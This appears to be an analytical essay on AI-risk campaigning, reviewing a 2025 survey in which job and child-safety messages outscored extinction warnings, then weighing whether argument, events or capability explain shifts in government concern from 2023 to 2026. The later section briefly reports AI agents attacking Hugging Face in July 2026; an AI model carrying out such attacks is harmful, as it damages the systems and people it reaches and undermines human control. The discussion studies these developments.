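Campaigners who fear extinction disagree about whether to talk about it. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigners should mostly talk about everyday concerns instead. Two of the four authors work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public about AI risk. The others work for Blue State, a campaign agency, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They say that warnings of extinction moved them to act, so they had no obvious wish to find that such warnings fail. But Seismic had already built its strategy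 around everyday concerns, and the result supports it.

They surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025, using 18 short messages about AI, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly selected messages, and the person chose which was most likely and which was least likely to make them take an action such as signing a petition or contacting a politician. A message scores well if people choose it as most likely more often than as least likely. Unlike the ratings in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, this method forces people to choose between messages.

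Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by messages about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction scored moderately well, those about inequality and mental health scored poorly, and those about existential risk scored lowest overall. Existential risk ranked last or second to last in most groups, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth.

The ranking compares how compelling respondents found the 18 messages, so campaigners can't use it to judge whether any message would persuade people to act. Existential risk could come last even if every respondent would sign a petition after reading any of the messages, as long as they found the ones about jobs slightly more compelling, and the ranking could look the same if no message would persuade anybody. The survey didn't require anyone to sign anything, and it had no comparison group that saw no message.

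Three messages are also a small sample for a whole theme. One message, about a chatbot therapist that made its user doubt reality, did so badly that it lowered the mental health theme's average. Without it, the average rises to zero, meaning that people picked the other two messages as best about as often as worst. A better-written message about extinction might have changed that theme's score too. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but seldom connected the danger to politics, because they thought it was up to them to retrain. The winning theme may therefore be better at getting attention than at getting people to act.

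Opinion polls seem to contradict the test. Trippenbach and colleagues cite polls in which about 60% of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI. YouGov found that 46% of Americans were concerned that AI might end the human race in April 2023, and 43% were in mid-2025. In the same month as the message test, the Future of Life Institute published a survey in which 64% of Americans wanted superhuman AI either delayed until it was proved safe or never built.

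The results are compatible, because saying yes to a pollster takes no effort. Someone can worry about extinction, want a ban on superintelligence, and still choose a message about their child when they can pick only one. Seismic's June 2025 survey of about 10,000 people in five countries found that AI ranked well below problems such as war, climate change and unemployment. Extinction warnings have wide but shallow support, which governments can ignore fairly safely.

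Trippenbach and colleagues have weaker evidence for their explanation than for their ranking. They think people push away reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to care about dangers they cannot relate to their own lives. They admit they have no direct experimental evidence of this for AI. Extinction headlines had a small effect in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, which suggests that readers do not simply reject the message.

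They hope that anger about everyday harms will produce rules that also help prevent extinction. A death linked to a chatbot might lead politicians to require independent audits and safety tests before release, which would also apply to more dangerous systems. But they concede that politicians might stop at parental controls. Campaigners who talk about children because they fear extinction could also lose people's trust if they hide that motive.

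### Argument, events or capability

The argument that AI could cause human extinction explains the changes least well, because it stayed much the same throughout. Bostrom had described most of it in 2014, and Yudkowsky had done so earlier. It can't by itself explain why governments took it up in 2023, dropped it in 2025 and faced it again in 2026. But it did affect how people understood events. Without it, the attack on Hugging Face might have looked like only an embarrassing security failure.

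Growing capability better explains the first surge. Ryazanov and colleagues found that news sites became more alarmed in the six months after ChatGPT's release. The articles they collected end on 31 May 2023, one day after the extinction statement, so the statement can't have caused the rise they measured. The pause letter and the TIME article came out during those six months and may have contributed. Bengio also said that the new systems had changed his mind. But capability kept growing in 2024 and 2025, while many governments became less worried. In January 2026, Amodei wrote that people were considerably closer to real danger than in 2023, although AI opportunity was now driving many political decisions.

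Politics and money seem to explain most of that reversal. Trump won an election, companies spent heavily on AI and on lobbying, and DeepSeek made the race with China look close, but none of this refuted the argument that AI could cause human extinction.

Events seem the most natural explanation for the change in 2026 because the dates fit. The agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and the calls to slow down came in September. Something similar happened on a smaller scale in 2025. Trippenbach and colleagues found that Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the extinction statement and the 28-country summit at Bletchley, then rose that August after reports about a 16-year-old who had killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT. Search figures are volatile and show only relative interest, but the reports of his death apparently raised interest in regulation more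 than the summit did.

Amodei himself gives capability more weight. In September he cited both the attack and the fact that AI had begun to speed up its own development. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI* reports that he called that growth a "warning sign". In November, UA.News quoted him as saying that no safety incident had caused Anthropic's delay. He had an obvious reason to say so just after selling shares to the public, but the statement is also consistent with what he had written since January.

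Events and capability are hard to separate because agents could not have broken into Hugging Face until they were good enough at hacking. Researchers could partly separate them by extending the sentence coding to the end of 2026 and comparing weeks that followed a powerful model's release but no incident with weeks that followed an incident but no release. They would also need to count extinction, fraud, jobs and security separately. The Business Times attributes the better prospects for safety laws after the November elections to Democratic victories and to public concern about security and the economy, and does not mention extinction among the causes.
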